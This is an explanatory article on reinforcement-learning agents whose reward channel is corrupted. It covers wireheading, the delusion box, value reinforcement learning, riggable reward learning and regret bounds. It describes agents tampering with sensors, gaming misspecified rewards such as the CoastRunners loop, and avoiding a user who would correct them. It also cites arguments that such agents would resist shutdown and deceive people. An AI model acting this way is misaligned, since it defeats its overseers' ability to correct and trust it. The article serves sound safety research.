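# Reward as evidence about a hidden utility when the reward channel is corrupted

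## True rewards, observed rewards and the hidden utility behind them

In reinforcement learning, a machine, called an agent, acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a reward, which is a score for the current situation. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent's task as learning from this experience how to accumulate as much reward as it can. Designers don't have to specify all good behaviour in advance, but the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the rewards. If the rewards are wrong in some situations, an agent that tries to maximise them will pursue the wrong goal there. Some researchers have therefore proposed agents that treat each reward as evidence of what their designers want. Whether this helps depends on how the rewards go wrong and on what else the agent can observe.

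*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) begins with a robot that cleans a house. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, for example that the robot is in the kitchen and the floor is dirty. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as vacuuming or driving into the hall. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Together with a reward for each state, these parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It is called Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has experienced so far.

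The robot's designers want a clean house, but cleanliness is hard to measure, so they might have a program score camera images or have the owner press a button. The observed reward is the number the robot receives. The true reward is the number the state of the house should get according to the designers' real intent, and the robot never sees it. When the camera works properly, the program gives a spotless kitchen with a true reward of 0.9 an observed reward of 0.9. Grease on the lens can make the program output a different number, even though the true reward is still 0.9.

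True rewards reflect a latent utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the board and gives a reward equal to that state's utility. Something may distort this true reward before it reaches the agent, and the agent receives only the resulting observed reward.

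### How rewards go wrong

A reward can mislead even when it is measured correctly, because it may be misspecified. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Everitt and colleagues put the true reward of that loop at zero, since the boat makes no progress and loses.

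The next example is a sensor fault. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. Here the designers' idea of a good score may have been sound.

An agent can also seize the reward channel and give itself full reward. This is usually called wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the term to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres.

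The remaining kind of corruption involves no ordinary reward signal. Some agents infer what a person wants from their behavior, which they can misread. For example, a robot might see its owner hunting for keys in the hallway every morning and conclude that the hallway is the owner's favorite place. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of systematic mistake as corruption too, because the agent assigns far too high a value to one state.

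Tampering is any action that changes the feedback an agent receives without improving the state of the world. Rewiring the sensor is the obvious example, but stepping into the shower to short-circuit the sensor also counts.

### A model of corrupt reward

To treat all of these as one problem, Everitt and colleagues define the corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. It is a tuple, an ordered list, of six items:

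μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions and R a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. T is the transition function, with T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Ṙ is the true reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. These five items form an ordinary Markov decision process. The addition is C, the corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes:

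R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

A dot marks what is true, and a hat marks what the agent observes. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. In a kitchen with a clean lens, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. For the boat, C raises the reward on the lagoon loop, and for the wireheading agent, it corrupts the reward in whichever states follow the hijack. The model represents any mismatch between the true and observed rewards at each state without representing its cause. This makes it very general, but it also means the tuple doesn't distinguish a fault the agent stumbled upon from one it built.

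T, Ṙ and C are fixed, but the agent does not know them. Its policy can depend only on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed.

The measure of success is regret: how much less true reward an agent collects than an optimal agent that knows the environment. Write Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀) for the true reward that policy π can expect to accumulate by time t in environment μ, starting from state s₀. Then

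Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [Ġ_t(μ, π′, s₀) − Ġ_t(μ, π, s₀)]

A robot spends 100 steps in the shower, where its true reward is 0 per step but its observed reward totals 100, the maximum possible. It could have spent those steps in the kitchen at a true reward of 0.9 per step, so its regret is 90.

Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, Everitt and colleagues judge it over a class M of CRMDPs, built from every combination of the transition, reward and corruption functions that the designers regard as possible. Worst-case regret is the largest regret that the policy suffers anywhere in the class:

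Reg(M, π, s₀, t) = max over μ in M of Reg(μ, π, s₀, t)

Worst-case regret is a severe standard, because a policy that cleans well in nine houses and fails in a tenth is judged only on the tenth. The achievable regret therefore depends heavily on how much the class of environments contains. If the class includes every true reward function and every corruption function, no policy can push worst-case regret below half of its maximum.

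### Why corruption is harder than noise

Reinforcement learning has long allowed for noisy rewards. If the camera reads a spotless kitchen as 0.85 on one visit and 0.95 on the next, and errs upwards as much as downwards, the average over many visits approaches 0.9. This works because the observed reward is an unbiased estimate of the true one. A corrupted reward may be biased, and Everitt and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to this. The shower reads 1 on every visit, so more data only makes the robot more confident in the wrong figure.

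One also cannot assume that the error is small. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward differ by at most some ε, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have the maximum observed reward and a true reward near zero.

Even very large errors can be manageable if most samples are clean. In the model of *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), an adversary replaces the reward with some fixed probability at each step and may choose any value, however large. One such value can make an average badly wrong, but a median is more robust. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) covers the case where uncorrupted rewards are exact. After enough steps, most samples for each pair of state and action are clean, so the median is the true reward. In the shower,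 every sample is corrupt, so the median and the mean are both 1, which is wrong.

Language model training now provides a practical example of this contrast. Developers often reward a model using a verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong, and verifiers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these mistakes by two rates, one for wrong answers accepted and one for right answers rejected, and corrects the training signal for them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes a simple case where the marks for a whole group of answers flip together with probability p, which multiplies the expected training signal by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3, the model still learns in the right direction, with the signal at 40 percent of its strength. The paper notes that this result is specific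 to its flipping rule and does not apply to faulty verifiers in general.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the reason for that caution. An error is random if it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger an error only if the error is systematic. The shower is an extreme case of systematic error, and a robot seeking high reward will go there for the same reason it goes to a clean kitchen.

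### Three agents

Several papers from 2011 and 2012 started much of the modern discussion about what an agent should maximise when the reward it receives may be wrong.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to alter its own observations. The agents were patterned on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal but uncomputable learner. Suppose an agent that maximises reward assigns probability P to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. If the box exists, the agent can use it to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its expected reward per step from using the box is at least P. If it doesn't use the box, it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). When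 r̄ is 0.5, for example, it will use the box, at the latest, once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau found that reward as such was not the culprit. An agent with a fixed goal also used the box, because its goal was a condition on observations, which it could fake. So did an agent that sought to predict its inputs, since it could feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four they examined, only an agent that sought knowledge avoided constant use of the box, which could teach it nothing about the world outside. (They offered these as "statements" with "arguments", mostly short of full proofs.)

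Hibbard instead defined utility over the world. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility as a function of that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy based on that belief, not on anything he can see or hear.

He then builds a toy world of three binary variables, which run through a fixed cycle except for a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores when its action matches the third. It can overwrite its own observations, but it leaves them alone because its model predicts that overwriting them would make it lose track of the slips and guess worse. Hibbard acknowledges that this one example doesn't prove the result for a broad class of agents, and that in a world without random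 slips the agent would no longer need to observe once it had an accurate model. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, giving the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and Hutter see the larger drawback as the need for somebody to write the utility function. This is fairly easy for chess, where winning positions get 1 and losing positions −1. It is very hard for a goal like making humans happy, and harder still if the function must refer to the inner workings of a neural network that its designers cannot interpret.

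*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) objects that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from its observations. In the chess example, such an agent uses its rewards to infer which positions count as wins, and then tries to reach those positions. Everitt and Hutter judge that the reward-maximiser is easy to control but wireheads, while an agent with a hand-written utility function does not wirehead but is hard to control. For value learning, they answer "depends" on both control and wireheading.

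A CRMDP lets us state exactly how maximising reward differs from learning from it. A reward-maximiser and a CR agent both hold a probability distribution over the environments in the class, and both update it as they observe states and rewards. The reward-maximiser chooses the policy with the highest expected total observed reward, R̂, whereas the CR agent chooses the one with the highest expected total true reward, Ṙ, and uses the observed reward only as evidence. If the CR agent's experience gives it reason to think that the shower is corrupt, it stays out of the shower, however high the observed reward is there.

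Hibbard remarks in passing that if rewards accurately indicate what an agent should do, that is already "significant knowledge about the environment". A designer who supplies a reward instead of a utility function is therefore still assuming that the reward is accurate, and corruption makes that assumption false.

### Reward in infancy

Hibbard's agent acts on a training utility function until a chosen time step, so that it learns the environment, and then switches to its mature utility function. Other authors confine the reward itself to an early stage. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) propose an "infant" agent, deliberately modelled on children, that uses rewards only to bootstrap its values. *Value Internalization* (2024) points out that a caregiver's approval shapes what a child learns to value, but the caregiver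 will not always be there. An ordinary reinforcement learner loses rewarded behaviour soon after the rewards stop, whereas people keep it, so they must somehow internalize the values.

A bootstrapping agent forms lasting values during a sensitive period and acts on them afterwards, so the effect of corruption depends on when it occurs. If the agent gives later rewards little weight, it has little to gain by seizing control of the reward channel as an adult. But for the same reason, uncorrupted rewards in adulthood will do little to correct a value it formed in the first weeks because of grease on the lens. Even if the sensitive period is only a small part of the agent's life, an error within it can reduce true reward at every later step.

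The young agent may also interfere with what it is taught. Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values as it develops already has some values while it learns, which may give it a motive to steer the process. If a CR agent observes rewards all its life, later evidence may expose an early mistake, but a bootstrapping agent has to get its values right, or nearly right, from its first rewards.

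## The view that treating reward as evidence removes the motive to tamper

An agent that pursues true reward seems to have no reason to break its own sensor, because a false reading doesn't improve the world. Everitt and Hutter tried to make this intuition precise in a scheme they call value reinforcement learning. They found that learning from rewards does not by itself remove the motive to tamper, because an agent that can choose what evidence it will receive can steer itself towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. They then proved that adding a constraint on the agent's actions removes this motive.

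### Two beliefs about the same reward

The agent in this scheme takes only one action, a, which leads to a state s, and then observes a reward r. The true reward is u*(s), where u* is the latent utility function, but the action may have altered the sensor so that r differs from u*(s).

The agent holds two beliefs. B is its belief about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. Any reward-maximiser that plans ahead with a model already has a belief of this sort. C is the agent's belief about what is valuable, so C(u) is the prior probability that u is the latent utility function. (This C is unrelated to the corruption function in a CRMDP.)

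C also implies a probability for each reward, C(r | s), which is the combined prior probability of all the utility functions that assign the value r to state s. B and C should agree about rewards while the sensor works, but they disagree if the agent jams its sensor at 1. The agent can then be certain that it will observe 1, even though few of the utility functions it considers plausible assign that value to the state.

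After observing a reward, the agent updates C by Bayes' rule as though the reading were accurate:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Utility functions that disagree with the reading therefore drop to zero, and the others keep their relative weights. The value of an action is the utility the agent expects to see in the resulting state, judged by its updated beliefs:

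V(a) = Σ over s, r, u of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The reward enters this formula only as evidence. But after a reward of r, every utility function still in play has u(s) = r, so the expected utility of the state is exactly r, whatever the prior was. The formula then collapses to

V(a) = Σ over s, r of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

This is expected observed reward, so the unconstrained agent has as much motive to tamper as a reward-maximiser does.

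The problem arises because the agent updates as though every reading were accurate. If designers could specify how each state distorts the true reward, the agent could correct for the distortion and maximise expected true reward, as a CR agent does. Everitt and Hutter thought this would probably solve the problem, but feared that the distortion would be too hard to specify in most settings. Designers who cannot interpret the agent's internal representation of a state cannot easily tell which states contain a broken sensor.

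### Losing at chess on purpose

Their chess example shows how the agent steers its evidence. The possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also set its sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to a loss and u₂ assigns 1. The correct function is u₁, and the agent gives it a prior probability of 2/3 and u₂ a prior probability of 1/3.

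Suppose the agent loses and jams its sensor at 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a loss, so the reading raises the probability of u₂ to

(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The agent is now certain that losing was the goal, so the action scores 1, while honest play to the neutral position scores 0. The agent foresaw that it would come to approve of the loss, so it loses deliberately.

The constraint uses the gap between B and C. After the loss, the agent is certain to observe 1, whereas C gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if B and C agree about every reward in every state to which the action might lead:

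if B(s | a) > 0, then B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r

The constrained agent chooses the action with the highest V among those that pass this test. Its designers only need to be able to query the agent's two beliefs, not list the actions that count as tampering.

To see why this removes the motive, take the agent's possible beliefs after the reward and weight each by the probability of the reward that would produce it. Under the constraint, B(r | s) cancels the C(r | s) in the denominator of Bayes' rule:

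Σ over r of B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u) · Σ over r of [u(s) = r] = C(u)

The last step holds because u assigns exactly one value to s. So, averaged over the rewards it might observe, the agent expects to end with the beliefs it started with. Substituting this into the value function gives the no-wireheading theorem:

V(a) = Σ over s, u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent now ranks actions by the states they lead to, not by the observed reward, but it can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look is no evidence about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk is. Tampering would be like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. The principle that an agent's actions should not shift its expected values comes from Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection.

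In the chess example, jamming the sensor at 1 after a loss now fails the test. A loss without tampering scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so the agent tries not to lose.

The constraint allows some tampering. Everitt and Hutter write that a sensor stuck at 0, or one that swaps 1 and −1, also passes in this example. Under their definition, however, these sensors pass only in the neutral position, where the reward would be 0 anyway. After a loss, the stuck sensor shows a reward that C rules out, and the swapped sensor reverses the odds of 2 to 1. (The scores of 0 and −1/3 are unaffected.) With equal priors, the swapped sensor would pass even after a loss, because reversing even odds leaves them even. The agent would then draw exactly the wrong conclusion from the reading. The theorem rules out an expected gain from tampering, but it doesn't guarantee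 that the evidence is accurate.

### What the proof needs

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor settings (honest, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). It used seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The reward-maximiser always picked a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered its prior over utility functions to high precision, and under most parameter settings only honest states passed its test. Each agent made a single choice and could pick any state, so the experiment checks the algebra more than it tests a learning system.

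To make B and C agree wherever the sensor is honest, the designers need some states where they know it is honest. They can run the agent in those states, see what rewards it predicts, and solve for the prior over utility functions that produces the same predictions. The minimum number of these states is the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels. The experiment had ten functions and seven levels, which gives 10/7, and two well-chosen states were enough. With a million functions and seven levels, the minimum would be about 143,000.

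If there is grease on the camera lens while the designers fit C, then B and C will agree on the wrong numbers, and the constraint won't reveal the error. The proof that the agent learns the right utility function also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately alters it. Everitt and Hutter defend this assumption by noting that altering a sensor usually takes effort that the agent could use elsewhere. They accept that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent corrupting its reward by accident, or someone else corrupting it. Their defence is reasonable for rewiring, but the house robot can wander into the shower without intending to corrupt its reward. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, a CR agent faces the same worst-case regret bound as any other agent.

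The set of candidate utility functions might also include one whose utility depends only on what the sensor shows. No reading could count against that function, and an agent that gave it significant weight would want to jam the sensor as an end in itself. The appendix to the paper therefore restricts the candidates to functions that depend little or not at all on the state of the sensor.

Finally, the theorem covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left the sequential case open. In a longer task, an agent that maximised its current best guess at the utility function and revised that guess after each reward would have a reason to avoid learning, because its later self would pursue a different goal once the guess changed. The constrained agent avoids this conflict in the one-step case because it aims at utility as evaluated under its future beliefs.

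### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In longer tasks, an agent's early actions can affect what it later learns about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns a reward function while pursuing it. The paper describes the learning process as a rule, ρ, that assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each possible reward function R, given a complete history h of actions and observations. These reward functions correspond to the candidate utility functions in value reinforcement learning.

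A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives a probability to each reward function in each environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The history then matters only because it shows which environment the agent is in. A process that doesn't fit this form is influenceable.

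A learning process is riggable if the agent can push what it expects to learn in a chosen direction. This is possible when the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, depends on its policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while being a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable.

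Now suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 point from the child's score, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 under the banker function alone, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function alone. The child therefore accepts a certain loss under both functions in order to be judged by the banker function, which is easier to score well on.

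Their main theorem generalizes this. A learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabeled, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss under every one of them. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

Unriggability still doesn't remove the motive to tamper. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal. This resembles the swapped sensor with equal priors, except that here the agent gains from the swap. Armstrong and colleagues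 also prove a partial converse, that one can re-describe any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, given a rich enough set of environments. The two descriptions lead to the same best behaviour, so the chess-playing agent would still reverse its goal.

One remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default policy. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody will put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can put in its own. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that somebody would have put there had we never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging one.

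The experiment tested the idea on a small grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1, money gives a reward of 10 for a banker, and a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 for a doctor. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. The table compares a standard learner with the counterfactual one.

| What the agent knows about the parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
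|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer, so it avoids asking. Until it asks, its learning rule leaves the two careers equally likely, and half of 10 is more than the 1 for doctor.

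The counterfactual agent needs a default policy whose outcome reflects what people want. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process humans can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a drawback because the freedom to correct an agent later is most valuable when its designers may have made mistakes.

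The definition of uninfluenceable learning also assumes that there is a fact about what people want that the agent cannot change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) disputes this assumption and models people whose preferences shift through contact with an AI system. It compares eight definitions of alignment for such people and finds that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

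### Tracing the motive in a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to look for motives to tamper. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes represent the agent's decisions and the rewards it pursues. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path shows only that the goal is possible, because the effect along it might be zero.

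An agent can tamper with its reward function or with the function's input. The reward function is typically a program, and an agent might rewrite it or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Input tampering feeds the program false information without changing the program itself, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

The running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds, in which the designers want diamonds brought to a goal area. The program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, but a visit to the user corrects this mistake. Other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. A reward-maximiser sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.

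One simple fix is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function. But if it foresees that a later change would redirect its actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would govern all its future actions, it tolerates correction because it doesn't take correction into account. It then neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

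In the learning-based solutions, the agent expects correction and treats it as useful information. In one of these, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward function, which it never observes, and treats data from the user as evidence about it. Assistance games, where a machine learns a goal that only the human knows, take this approach. The causal influence diagram for direct learning has no path by which changing the data makes the intended function easier to satisfy, so the agent's only motive for influencing the data is to make it more informative.

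This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The data affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This would fail if, for example, other people could read the data and decide on that basis whether to cooperate with the agent.
- The data carries no information about how the world works, only about the intended reward function. Otherwise the agent might provoke the user just to learn from the reaction.
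- Rewards don't depend on the data itself.

Even when all three hold, the agent needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible intended reward function. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it cannot learn this function from experience and the designers have to supply it. A common choice is to assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of their goals, but this assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. With the wrong likelihood, the agent may dismiss a correct update as uninformative. The analysis of the grid assumes that a direct learner knows which sources are trustworthy, and with that knowledge the learner goes straight to the user for the update and disregards any untrustworthy source.

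In the other learning-based solution, the counterfactual one, the agent pursues the reward function that the user would have arrived at had the agent followed a safe default policy. This doesn't need a hand-written likelihood, because the agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions. But those updates must follow stable patterns that are the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds, and the reward function must meet conditions like the three above. In the grid, if the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent can work out that the result would be a reward for diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

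Both methods leave the agent a motive to seek information, which can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They suggest letting the user replace the learning process and having the agent plan as though this will never happen, so that it has no reason to prevent the replacement.

To address input tampering, they develop Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera still believes that the diamond is elsewhere, so it gets no reward for the picture. This approach requires a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Without such observations, the agent cannot tell success from failure.

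The analysis deliberately leaves out rewards that are wrong without any tampering, such as the one the CoastRunners boat received. The 2025 paper *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* similarly separates interfering with a measurement from exploiting one that works as designed but captures the goal poorly, and argues that the two need fundamentally different solutions.

### From motive to behaviour

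Recent work supports the claim that a reward-maximiser has a motive to tamper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can rewire its reward to a level above anything it could earn honestly, its optimal policy is to do so whenever possible, whatever it believes about its environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the agent would have to stop people from undoing the change or switching the agent off, which gives it reasons to preserve itself and deceive people even before it tampers.

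But these results, like the theorems on the other side, concern agents that choose optimally, and trained systems often don't. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a homeostatic reward, which an agent gets for keeping some quantity near a set level, and proves a limit on how much of this reward an agent can get. A standard learning algorithm tampered with the signal anyway. The paper attributes the tampering to the learner, not to the behavior that is optimal under the signal. A proof that tampering isn't worthwhile therefore doesn't show that a trained agent won't tamper.

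Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a practical method related to these ideas, in which the agent judges a possible change to its values by its current values. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using its current estimates of reward and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. If these scores are within ε of the copies' true returns, keeping the experience can lower true return by at most 2ε compared with discarding it, but ε isn't guaranteed to be small.

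The method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in four grid worlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three simulated robot tasks. It first needs a set of experiences free of reward hacking. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these in safe copies of the environment that offered no opportunity to cheat. In one grid world, 300 training steps in the safe copy were enough for all ten runs to avoid hacking. Without this training, the method did no better than the ordinary learner it was meant to protect.

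Much of the protection seems to come from the clean early data. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward estimates learned from that data worked as well as training on the true reward, although freezing failed badly where the estimates contained errors. In a task where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a world model that the bucket could not corrupt. They also acknowledge that the method would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners. An agent that has already learned to value the points has no reason to stop circling for more of them, and poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences in the same way.

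## The view that reward alone cannot reveal the goal

Opryshko and colleagues' agent depended on early experiences that the researchers knew were uncorrupted. An agent without such experiences has only its observed rewards, and Everitt and colleagues proved that it cannot infer from them what its designers want without an added assumption about the corruption. More surprisingly, they also proved that a CR agent, which uses reward only as evidence, can do as badly as a reward-maximiser even when just two states are corrupt.

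### A world and its mirror image

Suppose that rewards come in evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and that the class of environments contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem states that every policy π then satisfies

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max over π′ of Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

So no policy's worst-case regret is less than half of the largest regret that any policy can suffer.

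The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻, in which good states are bad and bad states are good:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The changed corruption function exactly hides the changed rewards, because

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

In the original world, the house robot's kitchen has a true reward of 0.9 and the shower 0, but the robot observes 0.9 and 1. In the mirror world, the kitchen has a true reward of 0.1 and the shower 1, and the robot again observes 0.9 and 1. The shower's reading is now correct and the kitchen's is corrupt.

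The rest takes four steps:

1. The class contains both worlds, because it contains all reward and corruption functions.
2. A policy depends only on what the agent observes, so the robot behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.
3. Let H be the highest total that any policy can collect in the original and L the lowest. The highest total in the mirror is then t − L, because the worst policy in one world is the best in the other.
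4. The robot's regret is H − G in the original and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror. These add up to H − L, so at least one of them is half of H − L or more.

The largest possible regret in that pair of worlds is H − L, and the theorem follows from choosing the pair where this difference is greatest. Over 100 steps in the house, H is 90 and L is 0. A robot that stays in the kitchen has no regret in the original world and a regret of 90 in the mirror world. A robot that divides its time evenly between the two rooms has a regret of 45 in each world.

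Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They write that without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is true on average, because if a world and its mirror image are equally likely, every policy, including a random one, has an expected total true reward of t/2.

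As a statement about worst-case regret, however, it is stronger than the theorem. In a house with two rooms, a robot might have 100 actions, 99 that lead to the shower and one that leads to the kitchen. A robot that picks actions at random spends 99 percent of its time in the shower. If the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and the shower 0, its regret is 0.99 per step. A robot that tosses a coin to choose the room never has a regret above 0.5 per step, whatever the true rewards are. The largest possible regret is 1 per step, so the theorem's limit is 0.5. The coin-tossing robot achieves this limit, and the random robot's worst-case regret is almost twice as high.

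The comment does hold for an agent that chooses at random among states instead of actions, if every state is one action away. If there are n such states and the reward readings are uninformative, there is at least one state where any given policy spends at most 1/n of its time, and that state may be the only good one. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below 1 − 1/n per step, and choosing evenly among the states achieves this bound.

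### Two corrupt rooms out of ten

The natural response is to assume less corruption. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can travel from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and good states are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least 0.5. Being able to stay in any state is unusual outside toy problems, but a failure in an easy environment is a stronger negative result.

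Even so, some classes of environments that meet all these conditions defeat both agents. If n is the number of risky states, the reward-maximiser and the CR agent can each suffer a long-run regret per step of

1 − 1/n

In one example, a house has ten risky rooms, and an agent can move directly to any of them from anywhere with one action. The reward reading is 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2 and so on up to 1 in room 10, and at most two rooms are corrupt. There may also be safe rooms, but their true reward is only 0.1. The reward-maximiser explores the house and settles in room 10, and so does a CR agent that thinks most readings are accurate.

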